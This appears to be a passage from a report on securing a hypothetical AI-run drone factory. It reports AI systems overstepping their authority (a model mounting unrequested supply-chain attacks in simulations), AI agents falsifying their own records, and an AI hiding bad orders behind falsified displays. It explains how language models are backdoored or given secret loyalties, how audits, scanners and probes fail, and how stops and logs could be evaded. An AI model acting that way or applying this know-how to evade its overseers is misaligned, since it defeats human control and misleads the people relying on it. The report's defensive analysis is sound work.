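The "lifecycle" clause in the draft asked states to ensure human judgment and control throughout a weapon's life. If that includes manufacture, an AI could not change the drones' targeting software or release them without some human involvement. But negotiators seem to have been thinking mainly of design, testing and training, and Türkiye put on record that nothing in the September report should affect legitimate industrial activities.

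States have limited the number of weapons before. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe allowed NATO and the Soviet-led alliance 20,000 tanks each, and inspectors visited bases to count them. Russia left the treaty in 2023. No comparable treaty covers small attack drones.

### Verifying a software setting

A limit on autonomy would be harder to check than a limit on the number of weapons, because a permitted drone and a forbidden one may differ by a single setting. An inspector who opened them up would find the same camera and processor in both.

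Inspectors would learn more from reading the code, but few armies would allow it. A rival who knew how a drone recognises tanks would also know how to disguise them. Türkiye explicitly rejected any duty to share source code or training data.

Inspectors could instead check something less secret, such as a *cryptographic hash* of a drone's software. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file, and in practice it changes whenever the file does. If the hash matches that of an approved version, the drone has the same software, provided that its hardware reports the hash correctly. A match does not show how the software behaves, so inspectors would still have to test the approved version, perhaps by cutting the drone's radio link near a decoy tank to see whether it attacks.

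Tests can be cheated too. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. A drone could similarly detect a test range from its coordinates and keep its search mode off there.

Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 drones made in a month have a forbidden search mode, and that inspectors have a test that always detects it. If they test 300 drones chosen at random, their chance of finding at least one offender is

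1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95 per cent.

Inspectors could manage to test 300 drones a month, but an update the night after a test could install the search mode on all 10,000 drones, so the test results would be reliable only until the next update. Inspectors would need to monitor the update server continuously or return after every new version.

A treaty could also require drones to record who or what chose each target, so that investigators could ask for the records after a suspicious attack. A small attack drone destroys itself when it strikes, so it would have to transmit the record first. Jamming that cuts the pilot's link to the drone would often block that transmission too.

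Humanitarian treaties can work without inspectors. The protocol on blinding lasers has none, and armies have largely kept to it. But blinding lasers did little that other weapons could not. A drone that finds targets despite jamming could win battles, so each side in a war would have a reason to cheat and to suspect the other of cheating. Negotiators could make cheating easier to detect by limiting features that a software update cannot change, such as a drone's battery capacity or the size of its explosive charge. The December draft sets no such limits.

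## Backdoors and hijacking

Inspectors have to look for functions that a weapon's owner may have hidden, and the owner has the same difficulty finding functions hidden by someone else. A *backdoor* is a hidden function in hardware, software or an AI model that gives someone access or changes the system's behaviour when it receives a signal. *Hijacking* means taking over a working system from outside by sending it commands or false data that it accepts.

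Backdoors and hijacking differ mainly in timing. A backdoor is already there when the owner first switches the system on, so the owner has to check suppliers and developers before delivery. A hijacker comes later and may never have touched the equipment, so the owner has to guard against hijacking every day. Some attacks combine the two, such as when a thief takes over a robot through remote access that its maker left in for repairs.

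At the invented plant, an attacker might want to stop production, spoil the drones, steal them or command them.

| Point of attack | Who could plant a backdoor | Who could hijack it | Likely gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | The developer's staff | Anyone who can send it forged orders | Stealing or commanding |
| Training data | Anyone whose text or records the model learns from | Someone who alters records during retraining | Spoiling |
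| Chips | The designer or chip plant | Few people, since a finished chip is hard to change | Stopping |
| Machine controllers | The vendor or installer | An intruder on the plant's network | Stopping or spoiling |
| Update server | The authors of its software | Whoever steals its passwords or keys | Commanding |
| Radio links | The maker of the radio | An enemy within range | Stopping or commanding |
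| Finished drones | A parts supplier | Soldiers who capture one | Stealing or spoiling |

The update server is probably the most valuable target, because one intrusion could change every drone that accepts its software, whereas an attack on a radio link reaches only the drones within range.

An attacker may not need computer skills to hijack the AI, since a forged email from the ministry might fool it as easily as employees fooled the AI that Anthropic had running a shop.

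### Poisoned models

An AI model consists of code and weights, the large tables of numbers it learns in training. Ordinary malware scanners can find much of the malicious code. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains why poisoned weights are harder to find. During training, a poisoned model learns an instruction such as "if you see this phrase, do that", which does not appear in any line of code.

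Anthropic's 2024 study *Sleeper Agents* made the problem widely known. Its researchers trained models to behave normally until a marker appeared in the prompt. As Microsoft recounts, several kinds of safety training then failed to remove the behaviour. Training the models on inputs meant to provoke bad behaviour could teach them to hide it. But the researchers controlled the training themselves, so the study did not test how easily an outsider could plant a backdoor.

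Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how many poisoned documents an outsider would need to plant a backdoor in a language model. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK's AISI and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training text in which a trigger phrase preceded gibberish. Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100.

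Model size made surprisingly little difference. The 250 documents were only 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to poison a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1 per cent, which would have been about 155,000 documents for the same model.

A backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish could stop a plant, but it would not let anyone command it. In smaller experiments, triggers also made models switch from English to German or answer harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from the first stage of training survive the safety training that normally follows, and in one experiment further training on clean text weakened the effect. They also did not show that 250 documents would be enough to teach a complicated behaviour, such as sending one drone in twenty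 to a different address.

An outsider also has to get the documents into the training data. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes a 2025 case in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories. The Chinese model DeepSeek R1 learned from it, and users could then bypass the model's safeguards. Banerjee and Aarne still call this kind of attack "spray and pray" because the attacker cannot tell which documents will get past the developer's filters. An insider who can read the filters is more likely to get documents past them.

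An attacker may find it easier to corrupt the plant's own records. An owner would probably *fine-tune* the controlling AI, meaning train it further on a narrower set of examples, such as past inspections. Souly and colleagues found that in fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data, even when the clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000. If that holds for inspection data, a motor supplier that slipped in a few hundred doctored records might teach the AI to pass its faulty motors.

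The drones also carry their own AI models. Banerjee and Aarne imagine one that works normally until its camera sees a particular visual marker, and then malfunctions or refuses to attack. An enemy could protect its tanks by painting the marker on them. Ordinary tests would miss the fault because testers would not think to paint that marker on a target.

### Looking for the trigger

Microsoft released a scanner for poisoned models in February 2026. Models memorise some of their training text, and poisoned models are especially prone to repeating the poisoned examples. The scanner therefore extracts memorised text, picks out suspicious phrases and ranks them by their effect on the model. It often does not need to find the exact trigger, since part of one may be enough to set off the backdoor.

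*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner caught 36 of 41 models whose backdoors gave a fixed response, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. If an owner believes that one in 100 models on the market is poisoned, passing a scan that catches 88 per cent of backdoors lowers the chance that a model is poisoned from 1 per cent to about 0.12 per cent. An army that is a likely target might start from a one-in-five chance, which a pass would lower only to about 3 per cent. Both figures assume that the attacker did not choose a backdoor the scanner tends to miss.

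Microsoft says its backdoor scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and it has not yet tried the method on models that also handle images, which a drone would need. The scanner also requires the model's files, so it cannot check a commercial model that the plant reaches only over the internet. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's underlying idea on a model with a backdoor about Harry Potter. Of 512 short texts the model wrote without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. This did not test the full scanner, but it suggests that unprompted text from some models reveals very little about their backdoors.

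In a larger test, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026, *ToxScreen*) built about 800 backdoored models and tried four ways to recover the triggers. Three methods used the model's internal mathematics to search for a phrase that set off the bad behaviour. These methods found phrases that defeated the model's safeguards in general, but never the planted trigger. The fourth tried about 24,000 candidate triggers in turn and succeeded wherever the backdoor worked well.

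However, the researchers had put the real trigger on the list of candidates, whereas a real auditor would have to guess it. If the trigger were a pair of words from a vocabulary of 24,000, the auditor would have 576 million ordered pairs to try, and testing each on 150 prompts, as the study did, would require about 86 billion answers. Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor, but they also noticed that poisoned models' safeguards were often unusually easy to bypass with prompts. An owner could treat that as a warning sign without knowing the trigger.

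Detecting a backdoor as it activates may be easier than finding its trigger, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes the two as different problems. Researchers have trained simple detectors, called probes, on the signals inside a model. In controlled tests, these detected very accurately when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. A plant could run a probe continuously and halt the AI if the probe raised an alarm. Nobody has shown that probes would work as well if an attacker had trained the model to evade them. An attacker could also leave the weights alone and hide an instruction in the notes that an AI agent keeps between tasks, which a scan of the weights does not cover.

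### Secret loyalties

A *secret loyalty* makes a model covertly advance the interests of a particular person or organisation, known as its principal, while it appears to work normally. An ordinary backdoor links one trigger to one response. A loyal model would look for opportunities. If the controlling AI were loyal to a motor supplier, it might overlook a late delivery in March, approve a design in April that only that supplier's motors fit, and pay a padded invoice in May. Each decision could have an innocent explanation. (A loyalty to a general or a president would be more dangerous, because it could help with a coup.)

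Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built a limited secret loyalty into three sizes of Qwen, an open Chinese model. They trained the models to encourage users with extreme views to act on them if this would help one particular politician. The models did so in about 70 per cent of the conversations designed to trigger this behaviour, and in at most one in 40 conversations where the user expressed no extreme views.

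Auditors who could question the models but not look inside them found nothing, even when they knew what kind of conversation to try. They had some success only when they knew the politician's name, and their best technique then worked 17 per cent of the time. An owner who suspects a particular supplier therefore has a better chance of detecting a hidden loyalty than one who asks the AI whether it is loyal to anybody.

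Screening the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model rate samples of the conversations, and it identified poisoned ones even when they made up about 3 per cent of the data, though less precisely than when the share was higher. Screening requires access to the training data, so it can help a developer but not a plant owner who buys a finished model.

Banerjee and Aarne think that current models cannot scheme on someone's behalf across many different situations, but may be able to in the near future. They consider states the most likely attackers. They also single out executives of AI companies, who can often override security controls and give a business reason for doing so. A factory owner would therefore have to trust the developer's managers as well as its engineers.

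### Robots with remote access

The best-documented cases of hidden access in robots involve Unitree, a Chinese company with just under a fifth of the world market for humanoid robots. In March 2025 AHA!'s *CVE-2025-2894* (2025) disclosed that the Go1, a robot dog, contained an undocumented remote-access service. Anyone with a valid key could take complete control of the dog and use it to get into the network it was connected to. One of the two researchers who found the service had reported his suspicions to Unitree in December 2023.

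In a statement in TechBullion's *Unitree Robotics Responds to Cybersecurity Issues about Go1 Robot*, Unitree called this a vulnerability, not a backdoor, arguing that a backdoor requires concealment and intent. The company wrote that users could see the files on the robot and that the service existed to demonstrate remote control. It blamed hackers for obtaining a key that another company managed. It also pointed out that the Go1 was a discontinued model and went online only if its owner connected it. Unitree changed the key and shut the service down on 29 March.

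The company may be right about its intentions, but outsiders cannot check. Users can easily miss a file that no manual mentions, even if they could find it by looking. SecurityWeek's *Hackers Could Unleash Chaos Through Backdoor in China-Made Robot Dogs* reported that the service started once the robot detected an internet connection. For a factory manager, whether the service is called a backdoor would matter less than the fact that somebody else had access.

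IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) describes a flaw found later in four of Unitree's newer models, two of them humanoids, that gave an attacker within wireless range full control. An infected robot could then find and infect others nearby. The researchers who found the flaw had contacted Unitree in May 2025, but the company had stopped answering by July. After they published the flaw in September, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes.

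In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) found that the G1 humanoid sent data on its sensors and condition to outside servers every five minutes without telling its operator. In a weapons plant, even routine readings such as battery levels might reveal how many shifts were running.

Unitree's response seems to have improved. In August 2026, *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) reported that researcher Olivier Laflamme had found new flaws in the G1 that could also let an attack spread between robots, although he tested this on only two. The company repaired its part of the online service within about two months and paid him $5,000. The flaws in the robot's own software will take longer to fix. Laflamme warned that an intruder could switch off collision detection, which would be dangerous in a hall where 40-kilogram robots work near explosives.

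*Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) found that Unitree had not consistently carried its security fixes from one generation of robots to the next, and that many people in the field regard Boston Dynamics' Spot as the benchmark for security. Part of the difference may be that researchers examine Unitree's robots more. They buy them because they are cheap, so they probably find more of Unitree's mistakes than they would in a robot few can afford.

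### Foreign parts and kill switches

In response to such fears, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) barred imports of new models of foreign-made humanoid and four-legged robots on 28 July 2026, along with connected power inverters, which link batteries and solar panels to the grid. It warned that somebody could "remotely commandeer the robots", according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *With Chinese humanoid robots banned from U.S., can Atlas chart a path*. The Straits Times' *Trump administration bans new Chinese humanoid robots, to protect US AI build-out* reported that the FCC was likely to exempt many suppliers outside China. Requests to exempt a robot go through the Pentagon, according to HotHardware's *US Slams Door On Chinese Humanoid Robots Over Spying Threats*.

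AP's *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026) reported that Beijing accused Washington of protectionism. Kim Tae-hwang, a trade professor in South Korea, told Korea JoongAng Daily that the United States had security grounds for the ban but most likely meant to protect its own robot industry. The Unitree flaws show that the security risk is real, although a ban on one country's products does nothing about careless programming elsewhere.

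The ban would hardly affect the hypothetical plant. It applies only to models that have not yet been released, and the reported categories do not include the fixed robot arms that would do most of the assembly. It also does not cover the Chinese motors and magnets in American drones.

Weapons raise the same suspicion. In 2025 politicians in several European countries worried that the F-35 fighters their countries had bought from the United States contained a *kill switch*, which would let Washington disable them remotely. The Pentagon's F-35 office said that no such switch existed, and nobody has publicly shown otherwise. But a supplier hardly needs one, because the F-35 depends on American software, data about enemy radars, and spare parts. A buyer cut off from all three would gradually lose much of the jet's value. The customer for the invented plant's drones would depend similarly on the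 plant's update server, and would notice the loss of updates within weeks if the enemy kept changing its jamming.

In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the American chip company Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that the chip had any and argued that hackers could exploit a built-in kill switch. A buyer cannot easily verify such a denial, because a modern processor has billions of transistors and no practical inspection covers them all.

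### Stuxnet and Triton

Hijackers have already caused physical damage in a plant. Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, attacked the Siemens controllers that ran uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. It changed the centrifuges' speed so that they wore out or broke, while showing the operators recordings of normal readings. By outside estimates, it destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially admitted it. The plant was not connected to the internet, and someone probably carried the malware in on a USB stick, knowingly or not.

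The false readings were as important as the false commands. Iranian engineers saw centrifuges failing and had no reason to suspect the controllers. At the drone plant, a similar attack might tighten a screw slightly too far on every frame while the inspection system reported the correct value. The drones would pass inspection but break in flight. If nobody noticed for a month, the customer would have 10,000 of them. An independent gauge that sends its readings to a person and not to the controllers would reveal the error on the first day.

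Triton is more worrying for a plant with an explosives store. In 2017 attackers got into a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and reached its safety instrumented system, the separate equipment that shuts a process down when a reading becomes dangerous. They were apparently trying to gain control of it, but a mistake in their software made the safety controllers shut the plant down, and the investigation that followed found the malware. Nobody was hurt. In 2020 the US Treasury sanctioned a Russian state research institute that it linked to the attack.

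The attackers' further plans are unknown, but they had little reason to disable a safety system unless they wanted to be able to cause an accident. The controllers had a physical key switch to prevent anyone from changing their programs. This expensive safeguard failed because staff had left the switch in the position that allowed changes, which a person could have corrected in a few seconds.

States probably carried out both attacks, which required detailed knowledge of the particular equipment. Banerjee and Aarne treat Stuxnet as an example of how states sabotage military technology. A drone plant in wartime would be an obvious next target, and its owner should expect attackers who have prepared for years and practised on a copy of the same controllers.

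### Drones over Ukraine

Hijacking is far more common on the battlefield, where the attacker needs only a transmitter. In Ukraine, both sides use three methods. *Jamming* drowns out the radio signal with noise, so the pilot loses contact with the drone. *Spoofing* sends false satellite-navigation signals, so the drone miscalculates its position. In a full *takeover*, the enemy sends commands that the drone accepts as its pilot's.

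Jamming is the simplest way to interfere with drones and seems to bring down the most. The think tank RUSI estimated in 2023 that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month from all causes, with Russian electronic warfare a major cause. That equals the invented plant's entire output. Ukraine has used spoofing to lead Russian long-range attack drones off course, and some of them have ended up in Belarus. Publicly confirmed takeovers, in which one side flies the other's drone, are much rarer. Encryption makes them difficult, and the defender usually only needs the drone to miss.

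Soldiers also capture drones that crash or land, and engineers take them apart to learn which frequencies and software they use. How much this gives away depends on a design choice at the factory. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that all Unitree G1 robots shared the same built-in encryption keys. If all 10,000 of a month's drones shared a key, and each had a one in 1,000 chance of falling into enemy hands with the key readable, the chance that the enemy obtained it would be

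1 − 0.999^10,000 ≈ 99.995 per cent.

If each drone had a different key, the same enemy would obtain about ten keys and could command about ten drones, most of which would already have crashed. Giving every drone its own key would cost very little, because the plant loads the software anyway.

### Attacks run by AI

Stuxnet needed a team of specialists, and AI agents could make such work cheaper. In AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unrequested supply-chain attacks in 29.2 per cent of runs, which shows skill as well as a tendency to overstep its authority. An attacker who ordered the same attack would presumably succeed more often, because the figure excludes runs in which Astra could have attacked but did not.

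Even at 29.2 per cent, repetition would help the attacker. If each attempt had that chance of success independently of the others, ten attempts would give

1 − 0.708^10 ≈ 97 per cent.

The attempts would not be independent, since a defence that stops the first may stop them all, and a failed attempt may alert the defender. OpenAI's standard safeguards were off in these runs. They would also hinder an attacker with ordinary customer access, but not one who stole the model's weights or used an open model.

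A software supply chain is the most relevant target in the invented plant because the plant's update server is part of one. Taking over machine controllers is a different task that requires knowing how a particular oven or robot arm behaves. A wrong guess may stop the production line and reveal the attack, as in the Triton case. Human review can also stop a supply-chain attack, as it did in AISI's earlier exercise when the volunteer reviewer stopped an agent that had submitted malicious code.

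### Cutting the radio link

A drone that accepts no radio messages after launch cannot receive an enemy's commands, but it also cannot receive its owner's order to stop. Armies under heavy jamming have a strong reason to accept this tradeoff, as Ukraine's interest in autonomy shows.

Some arithmetic helps to show when the link is worth keeping. Suppose a customer launches 1,000 drones, of which ten would attack the wrong target, and that operators with a working link would stop eight of those ten attacks. Suppose too that an enemy who stole a shared key could turn all 1,000 drones on the wrong targets. If every wrong attack does equal harm, the link reduces the expected harm only while the chance of such a theft is below

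8 / 1,000 = 0.8 per cent per launch.

If each drone has its own key, the enemy would have to steal more than eight keys to cancel the benefit. Careful design therefore makes the dilemma much less severe.

Designers can also limit the link so that a drone accepts only the order to abort. A hijacker could then waste the drone but not choose its target. Losing all 1,000 drones this way would cost $5 million at $5,000 each, the average price in the Pentagon's March order. That is a serious loss in a battle, but the hijacker could not have turned the drones on a friendly unit or a hospital. However, operators cannot send a drone to a better target either.

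Both armies in Ukraine also fly some drones on a fibre-optic cable that unreels behind them. Jammers do not affect the cable, and the pilot keeps control until the drone strikes. But the cable adds weight, limits range and can snag on trees, so it does not suit a mass launch of 1,000 drones over long distances.

### When anyone can press stop

A remote stop for the factory creates a similar problem. The owner needs it in case the controlling AI does something dangerous, but an enemy would want to trigger it during a war. A false stop lasting one day would reduce output by about 330 drones.

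Suppose each person with a key to the stop has a 5 per cent chance a year of having it stolen and used, and a 10 per cent chance of being unreachable when the plant must stop. If these events are independent from one keyholder to another, three arrangements compare as follows.

| Who can stop the plant | Chance of a false stop in a year | Chance that a necessary stop fails |
|---|---|---|
| One keyholder | 5% | 10% |
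| Any one of three | 14% | 0.1% |
| Any two of three | 0.7% | 2.8% |

Requiring two of three keyholders is better than relying on one in both respects. An owner who fears a disobedient AI more than an enemy hacker should still let any one of the three stop the plant, because a failed stop may let armed drones leave, which is worse than losing some production to a false stop. These figures are illustrative and would be far too optimistic if all three people kept their keys on the same computer system.

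The owner must also decide what the plant does when it receives no command. If it runs until told to stop, anyone who can block the stop command can keep it running, including an AI that controls the network. If it needs fresh permission every day and stops without it, anyone who can block that permission can halt production. Requiring daily permission is safer for loading explosives and releasing drones. For printing frames, where mistakes do little harm, letting the plant run until told to stop would avoid many needless stoppages.

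A switch on the wall avoids some of these difficulties, because a hijacker in another country cannot reach it. But somebody has to be there to use it, so a lights-out plant would need at least a guard within a few minutes' walk.

### What the defences can do

Signed updates protect best against hijacking through the update server. The software's publisher adds a *digital signature* to the file using a secret key, and each drone checks the signature with the matching public key. If anyone changes the file on the way, the check fails and the drone should refuse it. Banerjee and Aarne recommend signing AI models too, at every stage of development, so that nobody can secretly swap a clean model for a poisoned one.

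A signature proves who approved the software but not that it is safe, because a developer unaware of a backdoor would sign the poisoned model like any other. If the controlling AI could use the secret key by itself, the signature would show only that the AI had sent the update. A person should therefore keep the key on a separate device and connect it only to sign a version that someone has tested.

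Isolation also helps. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches advised owners of Unitree robots to connect them only to isolated Wi-Fi networks and turn off Bluetooth, according to IEEE Spectrum. This would have cut off the Go1's remote access and the G1's reports to outside servers. But isolation can fail when people carry files in, as happened at Natanz, and a plant has to let in some files, such as orders and new designs. Isolated machines also miss security fixes unless someone installs them by hand. The drone plant gets only a few orders a day and a new design every few weeks, so a person could check each file and carry it in.

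Tracing a part shows the owner where it came from but reveals little about what it does. In 2022 the Pentagon stopped accepting new F-35s for about a month after learning that a magnet in the jets contained an alloy from China. It decided that the magnet was harmless and granted a waiver. The episode suggests that tracing can work but may take years, since hundreds of jets already had the part. An owner with limited time should first trace and test the parts that contain chips or radios, because a flight controller, unlike a magnet, can hold a hidden program.

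The Pentagon's September 2026 instruction on AI-assisted software development treats AI-written code as "unverified input" and requires teams to record which models, versions and important datasets they used to write or test a program (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). Banerjee and Aarne describe an imaginary case in which a company learns that its coding AI has been adding security holes for nine months. Nobody can tell the safe code from the rest, so the victims have to rewrite years of work. With the required records, a drone plant in that position could at least look up which programs the faulty model had helped write or test.

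The instruction also requires people to review AI-written code for subtle bugs and security holes, using the same kind of procedure as for human-written code. According to MeriTalk, approved AI services must also let the authorities audit and monitor their use. These rules are sensible, but reviewers have limited time. If an AI wrote 10,000 lines of new drone software a day and a careful reviewer could check 200 lines an hour, the plant would need about six reviewers working eight-hour shifts. A single reviewer would have to skim most of the code. The review also covers only code, so it could miss a controlling AI with a secret loyalty that writes flawless software but sends the drones to the wrong customer.

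## Checks built into the factory

A guard who keeps the gate shut unless there is a valid signature could stop a controlling AI from sending drones to the wrong customer, even without understanding the AI. Reviewing code would not stop such a shipment. The check works because someone else holds something the AI needs, such as money, explosives or a key.

The invented plant could have a check like this at every step from the order to the attack.

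| Decision | Check | Failure it prevents | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | A person signs a production order with a maximum number | An arsenal that nobody ordered | An hour a month, and an hour for each increase |
| Build | A bank limits what the AI can spend | Parts for extra drones | A few hours for each large purchase |
| Load explosives | A separate body stores and counts the charges | Munitions made in secret | Almost none, if it issues charges once a day |
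| Release | Two people approve each consignment | Drones for the wrong customer | An hour or two per consignment |
| Arm | The military holds the arming keys | Use by the plant's AI or by a thief | A few minutes per batch |
| Choose targets, attack | The army's command system is separate from the plant's | One AI that both makes and uses a drone force | About a day for each software change |

Local stops, logs that the AI cannot alter and outside audits would cover the plant as a whole.

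### Caps on drones and money

A production cap that exists only in the AI's instructions works only if the AI obeys them. The owner can enforce the cap from outside by limiting what enters the plant, for instance by telling the motor supplier to deliver no more than 40,000 motors for a signed order of 10,000 drones.

If 3 per cent of drones fail inspection, a plant has to start about 10,300 to deliver 10,000. An AI or a dishonest manager could then hide a few hundred good drones among the rejects. The cap should therefore apply to drones started, and somebody from outside the plant should count the rejects as they go into the shredder.

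Spending needs a monthly limit as well as a limit per purchase. If an AI can spend $10,000 per order without approval and places 20 such orders a day, it spends $6 million a month. That would buy 1,200 finished drones at the $5,000 each that the Pentagon paid in March. The bank has to enforce the monthly limit, because the AI may control the plant's accounting software.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, the 1993 treaty that bans chemical arms, sets a similar cap. Each member may hold no more than one tonne of the most dangerous chemicals on the treaty's lists, for purposes such as medical research and testing protective equipment. No government can raise that limit by itself. The army that buys the drones, however, can raise the plant's cap with a signature, so the cap restrains the AI and the managers but not the army. The cap also fails if a busy official approves a cap of 100,000 drones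 to avoid signing again next month.

### Counting the explosives

The explosives store is probably the best place for a check, because an attack drone without a charge is only a small aircraft. A separate body, such as the army's ordnance service, would own the charges, keep the only keys to the store and issue about 330 charges each morning. By evening, the number issued must equal the number in finished drones plus the number returned or destroyed. If the store issued 330 and the inspector finds 322 in drones and five on the returns shelf, three are missing, and the store issues no more until someone has found them. The plant loses no output on a normal day, since drones can sit overnight without charges.

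The explosive charges should arrive as sealed, numbered units. People can count 10,000 units exactly, but if they weigh ten tonnes of loose explosive on a scale accurate to 0.5 per cent, the error could hide the loss of 50 kilograms, enough for 50 drones at a kilogram each. Nuclear inspectors face a worse problem at large plants that process plutonium in liquids and powders, where the measurement error over a year can exceed the amount needed for a bomb.

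Counting also fails when each person relies on the previous person's check. In August 2007 a US Air Force crew flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana, believing the missiles carried dummy warheads. The people who took the missiles out of storage, loaded them and flew them all had a chance to check, yet for about 36 hours nobody noticed that the warheads were missing. A storekeeper at the drone plant who copied the AI's figures instead of counting would make the same mistake.

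The count also doesn't cover explosives that someone attaches later. Soldiers in Ukraine often fix charges to drones by hand near the front, so a buyer who has his own explosives needs only the drone. The plant would still have to check who receives its drones.

### Two signatures on every consignment

US nuclear forces use a two-person rule, under which nobody may be alone with a weapon. Each person must know the job well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In a Minuteman launch centre, two officers have to turn their keys together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both.

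Suppose that two people have to approve each consignment of drones and that each misses 5 per cent of bad orders. If their mistakes are independent, the share that gets past both is

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25 per cent.

Now suppose that half of each person's misses have a shared cause, such as one falsified display that both of them read. The display fools both approvers on 2.5 per cent of bad orders. Each also misses another 2.5 per cent independently, so the total is

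0.025 + 0.025² ≈ 0.026, or about 2.6 per cent.

If someone tried to get 20 bad consignments approved every year, independent approvers would let one through about every 20 years, and approvers who shared a display would let one through every two years.

A third approver who reads the same display would reduce the share getting through only from 2.6 per cent to 2.5 per cent. Giving the original two approvers different evidence from each other helps far more. If a tenth of their misses had a shared cause instead of half, the share getting through would be 0.005 + 0.045², or about 0.7 per cent. One approver could telephone the ministry to confirm the order, using a number that did not come from the AI, while the other opened the crates and counted the drones. Engineers who design emergency shutdown systems do a similar calculation, in which they call the shared portion of failures the beta factor.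 They often reduce it by installing sensors of different types.

Nuclear launch officers check whether the code they receive matches one in a sealed packet, but a person approving drones has to judge whether the customer should have them. The two-person rule also guards mainly against a disloyal officer, who cannot change what the other officer sees, whereas an AI controlling the factory might generate both approvers' displays. If it sent out bad orders only when it had falsified the displays, both approvers could miss far more than 5 per cent of them.

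### Keys the plant never holds

Someone who seized the plant would still have to arm the drones. The United States began fitting coded locks, called permissive action links, to nuclear weapons in the early 1960s, partly because it feared that someone might seize or misuse the bombs it kept in Europe. Nobody can arm a locked weapon without a code from higher up the chain of command. Some later versions disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts.

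A drone's fuse could work similarly. Soldiers would load the code before take-off, so the drone would not need a radio link, which an enemy could jam. The plant would never have the codes. If each code worked for only one batch of 50 drones, a thief who obtained a code could arm that batch rather than a month's output.

However, a competent technician could probably bypass the lock in a cheap drone fuse, whereas the builders of a nuclear weapon can bury the lock deep inside a device that few people understand. Arming keys would therefore be better at stopping an AI from launching thousands of drones at once than at stopping a thief who has one crate of drones and plenty of time. The AI could also leave out the lock if the plant made the fuses, so the army should supply the fuses as sealed parts and test a sample of finished drones.

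A lock provides no security if its owner leaves it open. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, said that the Air Force had kept the codes for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros until 1977 so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this.

The army also needs a command system separate from the factory's. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists several ways someone could take over an automated military, including political subversion, backdoors and cyberattacks, and adds that a group outside government might build a new one. With separate systems, an intruder in the command network could misuse the drones already delivered but not make more, and breaking into the factory would only give them drones they could not direct.

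The update server would connect the two systems, so the army should own it and test each new version before any drone receives it. If testing took a day and the design changed every three weeks, soldiers would fly the old version for one extra day in every 21. The separation between the systems fails if both run on copies of the same AI model, because one backdoor could then affect both. It also fails gradually if commanders let battlefield data flow directly into the plant's design software, and they would have good reasons to do so.

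### A stop that works in every mode

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which replaces an older machinery directive in January 2027, sets rules for stopping a machine. An emergency stop must work at all times, whatever mode the machine is in. Stop controls take priority over start controls, and releasing the emergency stop may permit a restart but must not cause one. If the network fails, the machine must not start unexpectedly, and nothing may prevent it from carrying out a stop command already given. Where machines work together, the stop must also be able to halt related equipment that would be dangerous if it kept running.

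These rules would suit an AI-run plant well. A button that cuts power to the robot arms works whether or not the AI cooperates, and a false alarm that stops the line for an hour reduces output by only about 14 drones.

But machinery rules mainly protect people from moving parts. Stopping the robot arms keeps them from crushing anyone, yet the AI could still buy motors and send out software. The plant's stop would also have to close the loading dock, freeze payments and disconnect the update server. Safety engineers usually plan for faults and human mistakes, not for a control system that tries to get around the stop. The regulation lets a machine in automatic mode restart without human intervention if this creates no hazard. A weapons plant should not allow automatic restarts, because its AI could then undo the stop.

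The regulation describes emergency stops as a backup to other safeguards, not a substitute for them. In a factory, the more likely failure is that workers disable a stop because it has halted the line too often for no reason. A monthly test by someone from outside the factory would reveal a disabled stop.

### Logs and scales

The plant's log should make tampering obvious, and it can do so without slowing production. Each entry can include a hash of the one before, so that anyone who changes an old entry has to change every later one. If the plant sends the latest hash to the customer and an auditor every hour, the AI cannot rewrite anything older than an hour without their noticing.

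A perfect log can still contain false entries, because the AI can record a good drone as scrap. OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their own records in July 2026, though on a small scale. The plant therefore needs instruments that send their readings to somebody other than the AI. If the director diverted 500 two-kilogram drones a month, about 33 kilograms a day would leave the plant without appearing on an invoice. A weighbridge accurate to 20 kilograms could detect the extra weight if the drones left on the usual lorry, and a camera at the gate could record any other lorry.

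### Inspecting a legal weapon

Outside auditors would compare the log with the stock, the bank statements and the explosives count. They need to arrive unannounced. Suppose that a diversion lasts one month and that any visit during that month would discover it. Four visits a year on random days would have a chance of

1 − (11/12)^4 ≈ 29 per cent

of catching it, and 24 visits a year would have a chance of about 88 per cent. Each visit might take a day of two managers' time, but the line could keep running.

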